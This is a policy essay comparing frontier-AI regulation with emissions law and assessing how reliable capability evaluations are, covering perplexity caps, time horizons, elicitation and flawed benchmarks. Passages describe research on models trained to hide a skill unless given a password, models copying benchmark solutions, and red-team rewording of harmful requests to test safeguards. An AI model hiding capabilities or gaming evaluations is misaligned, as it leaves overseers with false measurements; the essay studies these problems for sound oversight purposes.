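Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, so the regulator would decide what counts as acceptable, at least case by case. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which could lead to a limit on results, though not on the danger of a particular model.

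The Trump administration has relied on voluntary commitments. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who might use them. Because internal controls concern management, an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its testing procedure without judging whether the test could detect a dangerous capability.

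### Official guidance on measurement

Public bodies have begun to describe good evaluation practice without requiring it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published draft guidance on automated benchmarks for language models in January 2026. Automated benchmarks are the easiest evaluations to standardise, because a computer can run and score them repeatedly under fixed settings. Judgements about biological weapons may depend on tests with human novices, which are much harder to specify.

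The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, distributes Inspect, a free software framework for running model evaluations. Shared software lets different laboratories run a test the same way, which is one function of a monitoring standard. The software does not determine which tasks to include, how much effort to put into eliciting a model's capabilities, or how much error is tolerable.

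ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international standard for AI, specifies a management system. A company can earn certification for having policies, responsibilities and reviews without showing that its measurements are accurate, much as a power station can for its environmental management. None of these documents combines a reference method with a check on the instrument and a stated uncertainty, as the European standards for chimney emissions do.

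The AI texts leave more decisions to the regulated company than emissions law does:

| Text | Who sets the level | Who chooses the test | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Emissions Directive | Commission and Member States set the range, permit authority sets the limit | Standards bodies and permit authority | Permit authority, with test laboratories |
| AI Act, Article 55 | No level set | Standardised protocols, apparently not yet written | AI Office |
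| EU Code of Practice | Provider, through its risk tiers | Provider, using at least the state of the art | External evaluators, with exceptions, and AI Office |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Developer, through its framework | Developer | State authorities |
| Three congressional bills | Federal regulator could block dangerous models | Federal evaluations | Federal regulator |
| White House accord | Minimum standards for internal controls, due January 2027 | Not specified | Outside auditors |

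## Whether a measurable performance level can be written for a frontier model

A permit limits how many milligrams of nitrogen oxides (NOx) a coal boiler may release per cubic metre of gas. No AI law or code in force sets a comparable numerical limit on a model's capabilities. Several existing measures could be used to set one, but the most precise are the least directly related to harm. How useful each measure is also depends on which part of the power station it corresponds to.

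### Safeguards as abatement, evaluations as stack measurements

Emissions law lets operators choose how to keep a pollutant out of the air (abatement), for example with a catalyst or better burners. That choice does not extend to the measuring instrument in the chimney, which removes no pollution.

An AI evaluation is like the measurement of emissions in a chimney, in that it does not itself reduce danger. The model's safeguards are the closest counterpart to the techniques that reduce emissions. Power stations may choose those techniques but not how their emissions are measured, so a law that let developers choose their own evaluations by analogy would give them a freedom that power stations don't have.

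The EU's Code of Practice already treats safeguards somewhat as emissions law treats techniques. Measure 5.1 of the European Commission's text requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives an open list of examples. A provider can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse, screen its inputs and outputs, or release it to vetted users first. Like the conclusion on noise from combustion plants, the list names techniques without attaching a level to them.

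Filtering a model's training data changes what the model can do, much as burning cleaner coal changes what forms in the furnace. Filtering its answers works more like a catalyst, because it acts on what the model has already produced. A regulator could therefore measure the answers both before and after they are filtered. Emissions law applies the limit where the gas leaves the plant, so only the measurement after treatment counts. An AI regulator would have more reason to look at the answers before filtering, because someone who steals a model can run it without the developer's filters.

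### Filling in the parts of an emission level

Cyber capability makes a good test case because computers can run and score many of the tasks. The right-hand column below gives an invented example of how a regulator might fill in each part.

| Part of the level | NOx from the 600 MW boiler | A model's ability to attack networks |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Nitrogen monoxide and dioxide, counted as dioxide | Breaking into a test network and copying a target file without human help |
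| Unit | mg per normal cubic metre | Percentage of test networks |
| Reference conditions | Dry gas at 0°C, normal pressure and 6% oxygen | Model version, safeguards on or off, tools, budget, time limit, hints, active or absent defenders |
| Averaging | Valid hours in a day or a year | Attempts at each network, then all networks |
| Range | 65–150 as a yearly average | None |

The parameter is already hard to define, because attacking a network takes several skills, such as finding a flaw, writing a program to exploit it, moving between machines and avoiding detection. A model may be excellent at finding flaws and poor at avoiding detection, so its percentage score depends partly on how many tasks of each kind the testers include.

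*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no interval scale, on which each additional unit means the same amount of improvement, as each additional degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. A chimney emitting 150 mg/Nm³ releases twice as much NOx per cubic metre as one emitting 75, but a model that breaks into 60 per cent of the test networks is not twice as dangerous as one that breaks into 30 per cent. The last few networks may be the only ones that resemble a real bank's. This is less of a problem for a limit than for a trend line, because a limit only requires the test to rank models correctly around one point. But margins are hard to set, because nobody can tell how much difference in danger five percentage points represents.

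The largest gap between emission limits and model evaluations is in reference conditions. A formula can convert a reading taken in gas with 8 per cent oxygen to the 6 per cent reference level, but no formula can convert a result obtained with one set of hacking tools into the result that another set would have given. The regulator would therefore have to fix the conditions before the test and decide how to update them when attackers acquire better tools.

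### How the number of attempts changes the result

The number of attempts is one condition for which a formula exists. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time, this chance is 40 per cent over ten attempts and 92 per cent over fifty. If a rule capped this chance at 50 per cent without fixing the number of attempts, the model would pass with ten attempts and fail with fifty.

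The regulator could fix a budget instead, since attackers care about cost. But if the price of an attempt falls from $100 to $20, a $1,000 budget buys fifty attempts rather than ten, and the measured result rises from 40 to 92 per cent although the model has not changed. This may be the right outcome, because cheaper attempts make attacks easier, but it also means that a developer could fall out of compliance by cutting its prices.

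The formula works for one task, or for several tasks that are equally hard for the model. Suppose the test has 20 networks and the model's average success rate is 5 per cent. If the model has a 5 per cent chance on every network, it will break into about 18 of them given fifty attempts at each. A model that always breaks into one network and never into the other 19 has the same average, but will still break into only one after fifty attempts at each. A patient attacker could do far more with the first model, so the law would need to specify separately how to average over attempts and over tasks.

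The suitable number of attempts also depends on the crime. An attacker looking for flaws in their own copy of a program can try thousands of times and test each result in private, while one inside a live company network may alert the defenders with the first mistake. So a regulator would probably need at least two sets of reference conditions, each with its own limit.

The range is harder to derive than any of these. A working group sets the lower end of an emission range at what the best performers achieve. If "best" meant the least dangerous capability, the best performer would be a model too weak to be very useful, and the lower end would be zero. The method makes sense for safeguards, where the group could ask how much harmful help the best ones let through.

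### Compute and perplexity

Some measures avoid the problem of choosing tasks by looking at how the developer trained the model. The simplest of these is training compute, which engineers commonly estimate as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a piece of text) in the training data. A model with 300 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

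An auditor could check that figure against a developer's records without running the model, but it measures an input rather than performance. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in 2029 would match one trained with 8 × 10²⁵ in 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the recent acceleration of Anthropic's models. Training compute also doesn't reflect a model's safeguards.

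Perplexity comes closer to measuring the model itself. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

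On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform common safety standards. The proposal would set limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach a stated milestone (quoted at length in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as a suggested measure.

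This is the most complete of the candidates. It has a parameter, a unit, a way of averaging and a possible range, since Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Its reference conditions are less settled. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured 13 models on text held back from its own codebase, which competitors cannot use to check the figures or test their own models.

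Davidmanheim points to another missing condition, which is how a model divides text into tokens. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 4,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 720. The loss per token is 0.90 for a model that divides the passage into 800 tokens and 0.72 for one that divides it into 1,000. Extra tokens lower this figure as extra air lowers a NOx concentration, and it can also be corrected. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives 0.18 for both models. OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment would not be hard.

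Perplexity leaves out what a model learns after pretraining, and no correction can restore it. In that later stage, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to teach it to solve problems and write code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply of 4 December, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on an index that Anthropic uses to combine results from many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores below o3, at 137. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

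Progress that doesn't lower perplexity could greatly weaken a perplexity cap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, writes that OpenAI's published data show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A cap set slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed nearly all the progress between the two models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among models anyone can download, performance at a fixed perplexity has improved about half as fast as the performance of the best models. If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the same would hold, especially if a cap made reinforcement learning the main way forward.

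According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan also objects that developers can change the measured perplexity by altering the training mix or the test format, and that a cap would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but people with no stake in either company have also raised the problem of gaming. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model trained never to produce the letter Z would assign it zero probability, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z would be infinite, however capable the model was. They expect that an auditor would catch anything so obvious, and they still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives but that a limit on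 pretraining alone is insufficient.

Even an honestly reported loss is a poor guide to harm. Pachocki admits to not knowing which capabilities will appear in the 0.68 to 0.70 window. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, so models improving at that rate would cross the window in about seven weeks. A limit at either end would work as a point at which to stop and check the available monitoring, but it would differ from an emission limit because better safeguards would not help a developer meet it.

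### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures a model's performance on tasks in an easily understood unit, the time skilled people take to do them. Testers time people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimate the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

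The estimates become imprecise at the top of the scale, where there are few tasks. On the previous version of the test, a model with an estimated horizon of 12 hours had a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described that version as nearly saturated. Longer tasks help, but timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would require 3,200 hours of skilled work.

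The human completion times are themselves uncertain. ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in them as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress at the current pace. That much error is tolerable for following a trend but awkward for deciding whether one model may go on sale.

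A time horizon also measures general ability at software work, so a company might pay for a model with a 27-hour horizon to rebuild its accounting system. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models do worse where success requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A horizon based on checkable tasks could therefore overstate how well a model would handle a real attack that required judgement. It could also understate the danger of a model with a modest horizon but unusual skill at one critical step.

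### Trials with people

A trial with novices, like the simulated attack described earlier, comes much closer to measuring harm. The performance level could then limit how much a model raises their success rate, for example to ten percentage points. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

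That is useful evidence about those models, but it would not show whether they comply with a ten-point limit. Suppose a trial divided 153 people into two groups of about equal size and a fifth of each group succeeded. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −13 to +13 percentage points, so the true rise could still exceed the limit. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers were already selling newer models. A trial with novices also does not measure how much a model helps a trained biologist with one difficult step.

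Evaluators may also find it harder to recruit a control group of people who will work without AI, or who have never relied on it, whereas an emissions laboratory can always obtain a gas containing none of the pollutant. METR had to abandon a similar design for measuring how much AI speeds up software developers. Its *Progress Report* explains that some developers declined to take part, or withheld tasks that they expected AI to speed up, so the raw data probably understated the effect.

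### Comparison with a model already accepted

Appendix 2 of the European Commission's code compares a new model with a reference model instead of setting absolute numbers. A provider may treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" if both models meet certain conditions. The new model's scores on benchmarks of general ability and of the particular risk must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk. It can then skip independent external testing and some other duties.

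This is the closest thing to an emission level in any AI text now in use. A real model's benchmark scores set the level. Running the same tests on both models under the same conditions removes much of the need for agreed reference conditions, because any weakness in the tools affects both.

The reference model's own safety rests on weaker evidence. The model qualifies if it has passed a full risk assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The provider must also know the reference model in detail. The Code assumes that providers know their own models this well, but to use another company's model, a provider needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the parameters. In practice, most providers can compare a model only with their own earlier ones. The standard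 therefore differs from company to company, unlike an emission range, which draws on data from competing plants.

Small gains in capability could also add up across models. The Code lets providers disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk, and a model that has completed its own full assessment can serve as the reference for later ones. Five successive models might each gain two points on a biology test without any single gain looking material, and the last would score ten points above the original. Comparing every model with the same fixed reference would prevent this, but the Code does not require it.

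The comparison exempts models behind the frontier from the full assessment. A company's most capable new model will almost by definition score higher than its predecessors, so it has no comparable earlier model and must go through the full assessment. Similarly, Commitment 6 of the Code does not require a provider to protect a model from theft if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. That threshold rises whenever somebody releases a stronger downloadable model.

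### A company threshold with a number in it

Companies rely on their own capability thresholds for their most capable models, and most of these are written in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research uses a number, so it is a useful test of whether numbers work better. In August 2026 the company reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered an overall speed-up of more than two plausible.

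METR, which read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

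Neither description was false. The dispute arose because the threshold set a number without specifying how to measure it. The result depends partly on which speedup is measured. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October, while most of the METR team judged that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and a slow stretch for Anthropic near the end of that period could make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

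METR's main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark index gave a factor of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. A power station with a reading of 1.9 and a limit of 2 would comply even without any allowance for uncertainty. The same reading would put the company over the limit under the Code of Practice, which counts uncertainty against the provider. Outsiders cannot tell which estimate is right, because Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains.

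On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows this because the threshold applies to an expected speed-up as well as an observed one.

An emission limit applies to measured emissions, so a boiler operator does not breach it by expecting to burn worse coal next winter. AI developers have good reason to act on expectations, because safeguards take time to build and a developer that waits for proof may already be using the dangerous model internally. The Code of Practice also requires providers to forecast when they will reach their next risk tier, and to act if risks will foreseeably soon be unacceptable. But a regulator cannot measure an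 expectation, and could hardly penalise a company for underestimating its own progress. A threshold therefore works less like an emission limit the more it relies on forecasts.

### Why capability is harder to limit than pollution

Better tests might resolve some of these difficulties, but others arise from differences between a model and a power station that no test will remove.

A working group would have very few companies to sample, perhaps the 5 to 15 that the Code's drafters had in mind. The American rule for hazardous air pollutants uses the best five plants as its benchmark where a category has fewer than 30. Among AI providers, the best five could be a third of the sector or all of it. A published range would also reveal a good deal about each company's results. A small sample does not by itself rule out a range, since a single plant can establish a best available technique, but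 it gives the group little evidence for distinguishing good practice from luck.

The data also age much faster. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold in a year. An EU working group may take four years to draft a document. At that pace, a document on frontier models would describe models that nobody used any more.

NOx is a waste product of generating electricity, so a plant operator loses only money by removing it. A model's capability, however, is what customers pay for. A company that sells a model for finding flaws in software is selling the same skill that an attacker wants, and its customers use it to repair those flaws. Capping that skill would be like capping how much electricity a plant may generate. The recitals of the European Commission's code address this problem by encouraging methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing beneficial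 biomedical capabilities, and they state that such precision takes more effort.

The AI harm that most concerns legislators is rare and severe. The damage from NOx is largely proportional to how much people breathe in, so it is sensible to limit the yearly average and tolerate occasional hours of high emissions. Averages are much less suitable when a single successful misuse of a model may kill thousands. If people made a million harmful requests to a model and its safeguards stopped 99.99 per cent of them, 100 would still get through.

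Finally, there is no agreed way to convert a test score into an expected amount of harm. This matters less than it might seem, because emission ranges have no such link either. A range for safeguards could record what good developers achieve, as emission ranges do for plants, but emission ranges are backed by air quality standards, and safeguards have no equivalent. If every developer's safeguards were inadequate, the range would reflect that inadequate level, and there would be no separate standard to check it against.

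### A level for safeguards

Comparable levels are therefore lacking for dangerous capability, for reasons more fundamental than immature testing. Such levels could be written for safeguards, where the natural parameter is the success rate of attacks. Testers take a set of harmful requests and try to get usable answers by rewording the requests, disguising their purpose or using other known tricks. The level is the percentage of requests for which they succeed.

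The missing parts can all be written down. A draft might require that, for each category of harm, testers obtain usable answers to no more than a given percentage of 200 requests. They would test the model as sold, make fifty attempts at each request with a published collection of attacks, and then give ten specialists five days to find new attacks. A working group could run that test on every provider's model to find out whether the best safeguards let through 1 per cent of requests or 10 per cent. Developers could meet the limit by filtering data, training refusals or screening answers, so they would still be free to choose their technique.

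The number of attempts matters here as much as it does for hacking. An attacker with a 1 per cent chance on each independent attempt has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. The figure also needs a second limit alongside it, because a model that refused every question would score perfectly. An AI law could limit how many legitimate questions the model refuses, as emissions law limits ammonia alongside NOx.

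Other gaps are harder to close. Unlike NOx, which does not adapt to the catalyst, attackers study safeguards and share what works. A test result may therefore be out of date within weeks, and the collection of attacks would need constant renewal. A developer that sells only to vetted customers may also need weaker refusals than one that sells to everybody, but an attack success rate does not account for the vetting. Where anybody can download the model, users can retrain it until it stops refusing. The test would have to include such retraining, and few safeguards other than filtered training data would be likely to remain effective after it.

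An attack success rate also does not measure how useful the answers are to an attacker. Two models might each let through 2 per cent of requests, one offering textbook chemistry and the other a working plan. The law would therefore still need some measure of capability to set how strict the safeguards should be. This would be easier than limiting capability itself. Thermal input determines which row of the NOx table applies to a boiler, but does not limit how large a boiler may be. A rough capability score could similarly determine which safeguards apply to a model. An error in the score would put the model in the wrong row, but would not affect whether the model was allowed.

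## How reliable AI evaluation is as a measuring instrument

A capability score can determine which safeguards a model needs only if its error is small compared with the gap between adjacent rows of the table. AI evaluators have no reference method like the one laboratories use to calibrate chimney instruments, but they have a growing number of experiments that measure how much a score changes when one test condition changes or another laboratory repeats the test.

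### The same model tested in three countries

In October and November 2024, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same tests on Llama-3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the American team measured 96.4 per cent, the British 94.8 and the Singaporean 89.9. All three had first shown the model eight worked examples, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight. After exchanging code and output logs, the teams traced the discrepancy to the limit on the length of the model's output and to the software that extracted its final answer. After the corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2.

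The American and British teams had reported margins of error of about half a point, while the Singaporean correction was 6.3 points. Such margins normally cover only chance variation, not faults in the scoring software. An institute working alone could easily have published the lower figure.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The British team's score was 73.3, the Singaporean team's 77.5 and the American team's 82.7. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions. Each score may be correct for the prompt used, but no formula can convert one into another.

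In a later exercise, the same network varied the conditions more systematically, testing two unnamed models on two sets of hacking exercises (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). The choice of exercises affected the success rate most. Rewording the instructions made no significant difference, and neither did removing a single tool, because the models found ways to work without it. But without the Python tool, one model used 13 times as many tokens on one set of exercises and the other 120 times as many. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's success rate and left the other's unchanged, so any single temperature written into a standard would suit some models better than others.

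The EU's AI Office, which enforces Article 55, has some first-hand experience of the problem. It was one of three members that ran these hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

### How hard the testers try

The token limit that lowered Singapore's score was an oversight, but most evaluators set their limits deliberately, and often set tight ones. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), working mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, measured the effect of looser limits. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They raised the token budget, let each model summarise its earlier work when it ran out of room, and allowed it to submit an answer up to 999 times. The gains below are averages across models, in percentage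 points.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
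| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap, so they cannot be added. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The table still shows that no single correction for weak elicitation would work for every test, because a larger budget added about 12 points on two of the tests and almost nothing on three.

The hacking results matter more for dangerous capabilities. On a set of 71 exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens per attempt, so their maximum performance is unknown. The bar for "still improving" was low, at one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. Looking for the maximum is expensive, because five attempts at each exercise could take 17.75 billion tokens for a single model.

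In the joint exercise, by contrast, both models stopped improving before one million tokens. The two findings are compatible because the tasks and most of the models were different. But a standards committee that had based a token limit on the joint exercise would have set it far too low for the other tasks. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually make better use of large token budgets, so a fixed budget is likely to understate the abilities of each generation by more than the last.

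The method could overstate some risks because it gave credit if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it was not. An attacker who can run a piece of hacking code finds out immediately whether it works. Someone following a chemical procedure may not, in which case repeated answers would help them less.

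Further training is another way to bring out an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Training these models on a few good examples was often enough to restore the full skill without the password. A developer that only tries different prompts could therefore miss an ability that a thief with a copy of the model could recover with a little training.

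Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* points out that this happens when evaluators use the same tasks to tune their prompts and to measure the result. The institute uses separate tasks for each, which is standard practice in machine learning.

Outsiders often cannot tell how hard a developer tried to draw out a model's full abilities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, compared what eight companies had disclosed about elicitation for their leading models in late 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their methods. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud were listed as "Not Mentioned". Even the three that disclosed something are hard to compare. OpenAI reported results over 12 attempts in its hacking tests, while Google DeepMind used between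 10 and 50. The earlier calculation of repeated attempts showed how much such a difference can change a score. OpenAI also named several techniques without specifying which evaluations had used them.

### Question formats and scoring rules

Scores on safety tests also depend on how testers ask the question. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored 60,112 responses from six models in a preregistered main study. In a smaller companion experiment, he asked the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Models looked 4.8 points less biased and 19.6 points less inclined to flatter the user in the open-ended version, but they scored 9.2 points higher on a general knowledge test in the multiple-choice version. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers, while another AI model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps combine the effects of format and scoring.

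The scoring rule alone could reverse a conclusion. If Gringras had identified refusals by searching for keywords instead of using an AI judge, four of his five exploratory findings would have been different. On a scale from 0 (useless for telling models apart) to 1 (perfect), he also estimated the reliability of a combined safety score at 0.251, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.879. With only six models and four benchmarks, that interval is too wide to show that combined scores are worthless, but it does not support basing a release decision on one. These tests covered bias, flattery, truthfulness and needless refusals. Whether tests for weapons or hacking skills are as sensitive to format is an open question.

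One remedy is to ask each question in many ways and average the results. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 15 models answered 2,365 school science questions in 32 configurations that varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. A single configuration was a poor guide to which questions were difficult for a model, with a reliability of at most 0.65. The average of all 32 was reliable for every model that did better than guessing. If errors in different configurations are independent, averaging five of them raises a reliability of 0.65 to 0.90, and averaging 32 raises it to 0.98. This would be cheap for school science questions but very expensive for hacking exercises that use millions of tokens each.

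### Flawed and worn-out tests

Evaluators can run a test perfectly and still learn little if the questions are bad. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs for models to fix, was for a time the most widely quoted measure of coding ability. Three experts reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in August 2024, and OpenAI used it to track capabilities covered by its safety framework.

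OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a review of 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, or about 82 problems, which is 16 per cent of the whole set. Some of the automatic checks required details that the problem statement never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so a correct repair that lacked them would fail. If a model could solve none of the flawed problems honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent. The best reported score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

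The second fault raised scores because the problems come from public software projects, which AI developers also use as training data. OpenAI found that, for some tasks, its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the official repair or the exact wording of the problem. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Since the two faults shift the score in opposite directions, nobody can work out a model's true ability from the total.

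Others had spotted some of this earlier but underestimated it. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test itself, had put the error rate at 5 to 10 per cent on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now carries the label "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted audit found 27.4 per cent of the 731 public tasks broken, while human reviewers found 34.1 per cent broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that found 15 to 24 per cent of tasks unsolvable. The audits used different definitions, since OpenAI also counted tasks whose checks were too lax, but even on the lowest figure about one task in seven was defective.

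The best models' scores had meanwhile risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, the top score must have included some successes on broken tasks. These made up at least 8 points of it on one of OpenAI's counts and at least 14 on the other. Lax checks would explain some of these successes, and copying may explain some of the others. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' own records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

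SWE-Bench Pro also shows that agreement between laboratories can prove little. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the center's staff reproduced the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, after repairing some faults in the testing software. The results matched even though the test itself had serious defects. Two emissions instruments would likewise agree if both had the same fault.

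### Occasional success, consistent success and small samples

A model that solves a task once may fail it the next time. In the joint exercise, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 57 per cent of the tasks in the easier set. The figure for the other model was 49 per cent. An average success rate does not show how consistent a model is, as in the earlier example of the 20 test networks.

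*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests consistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four similar ones. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The researchers kept only starting questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73 per cent of the remaining errors involved looking at pictures. The exact figures are therefore weak evidence about weapons or hacking, but the gap between the two ways of scoring matters for any law.

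A single-try average is a poor measure of both dangerous capability and safeguards, because a regulator needs to know whether a model can succeed at a dangerous task at all and how consistently its safeguards work.

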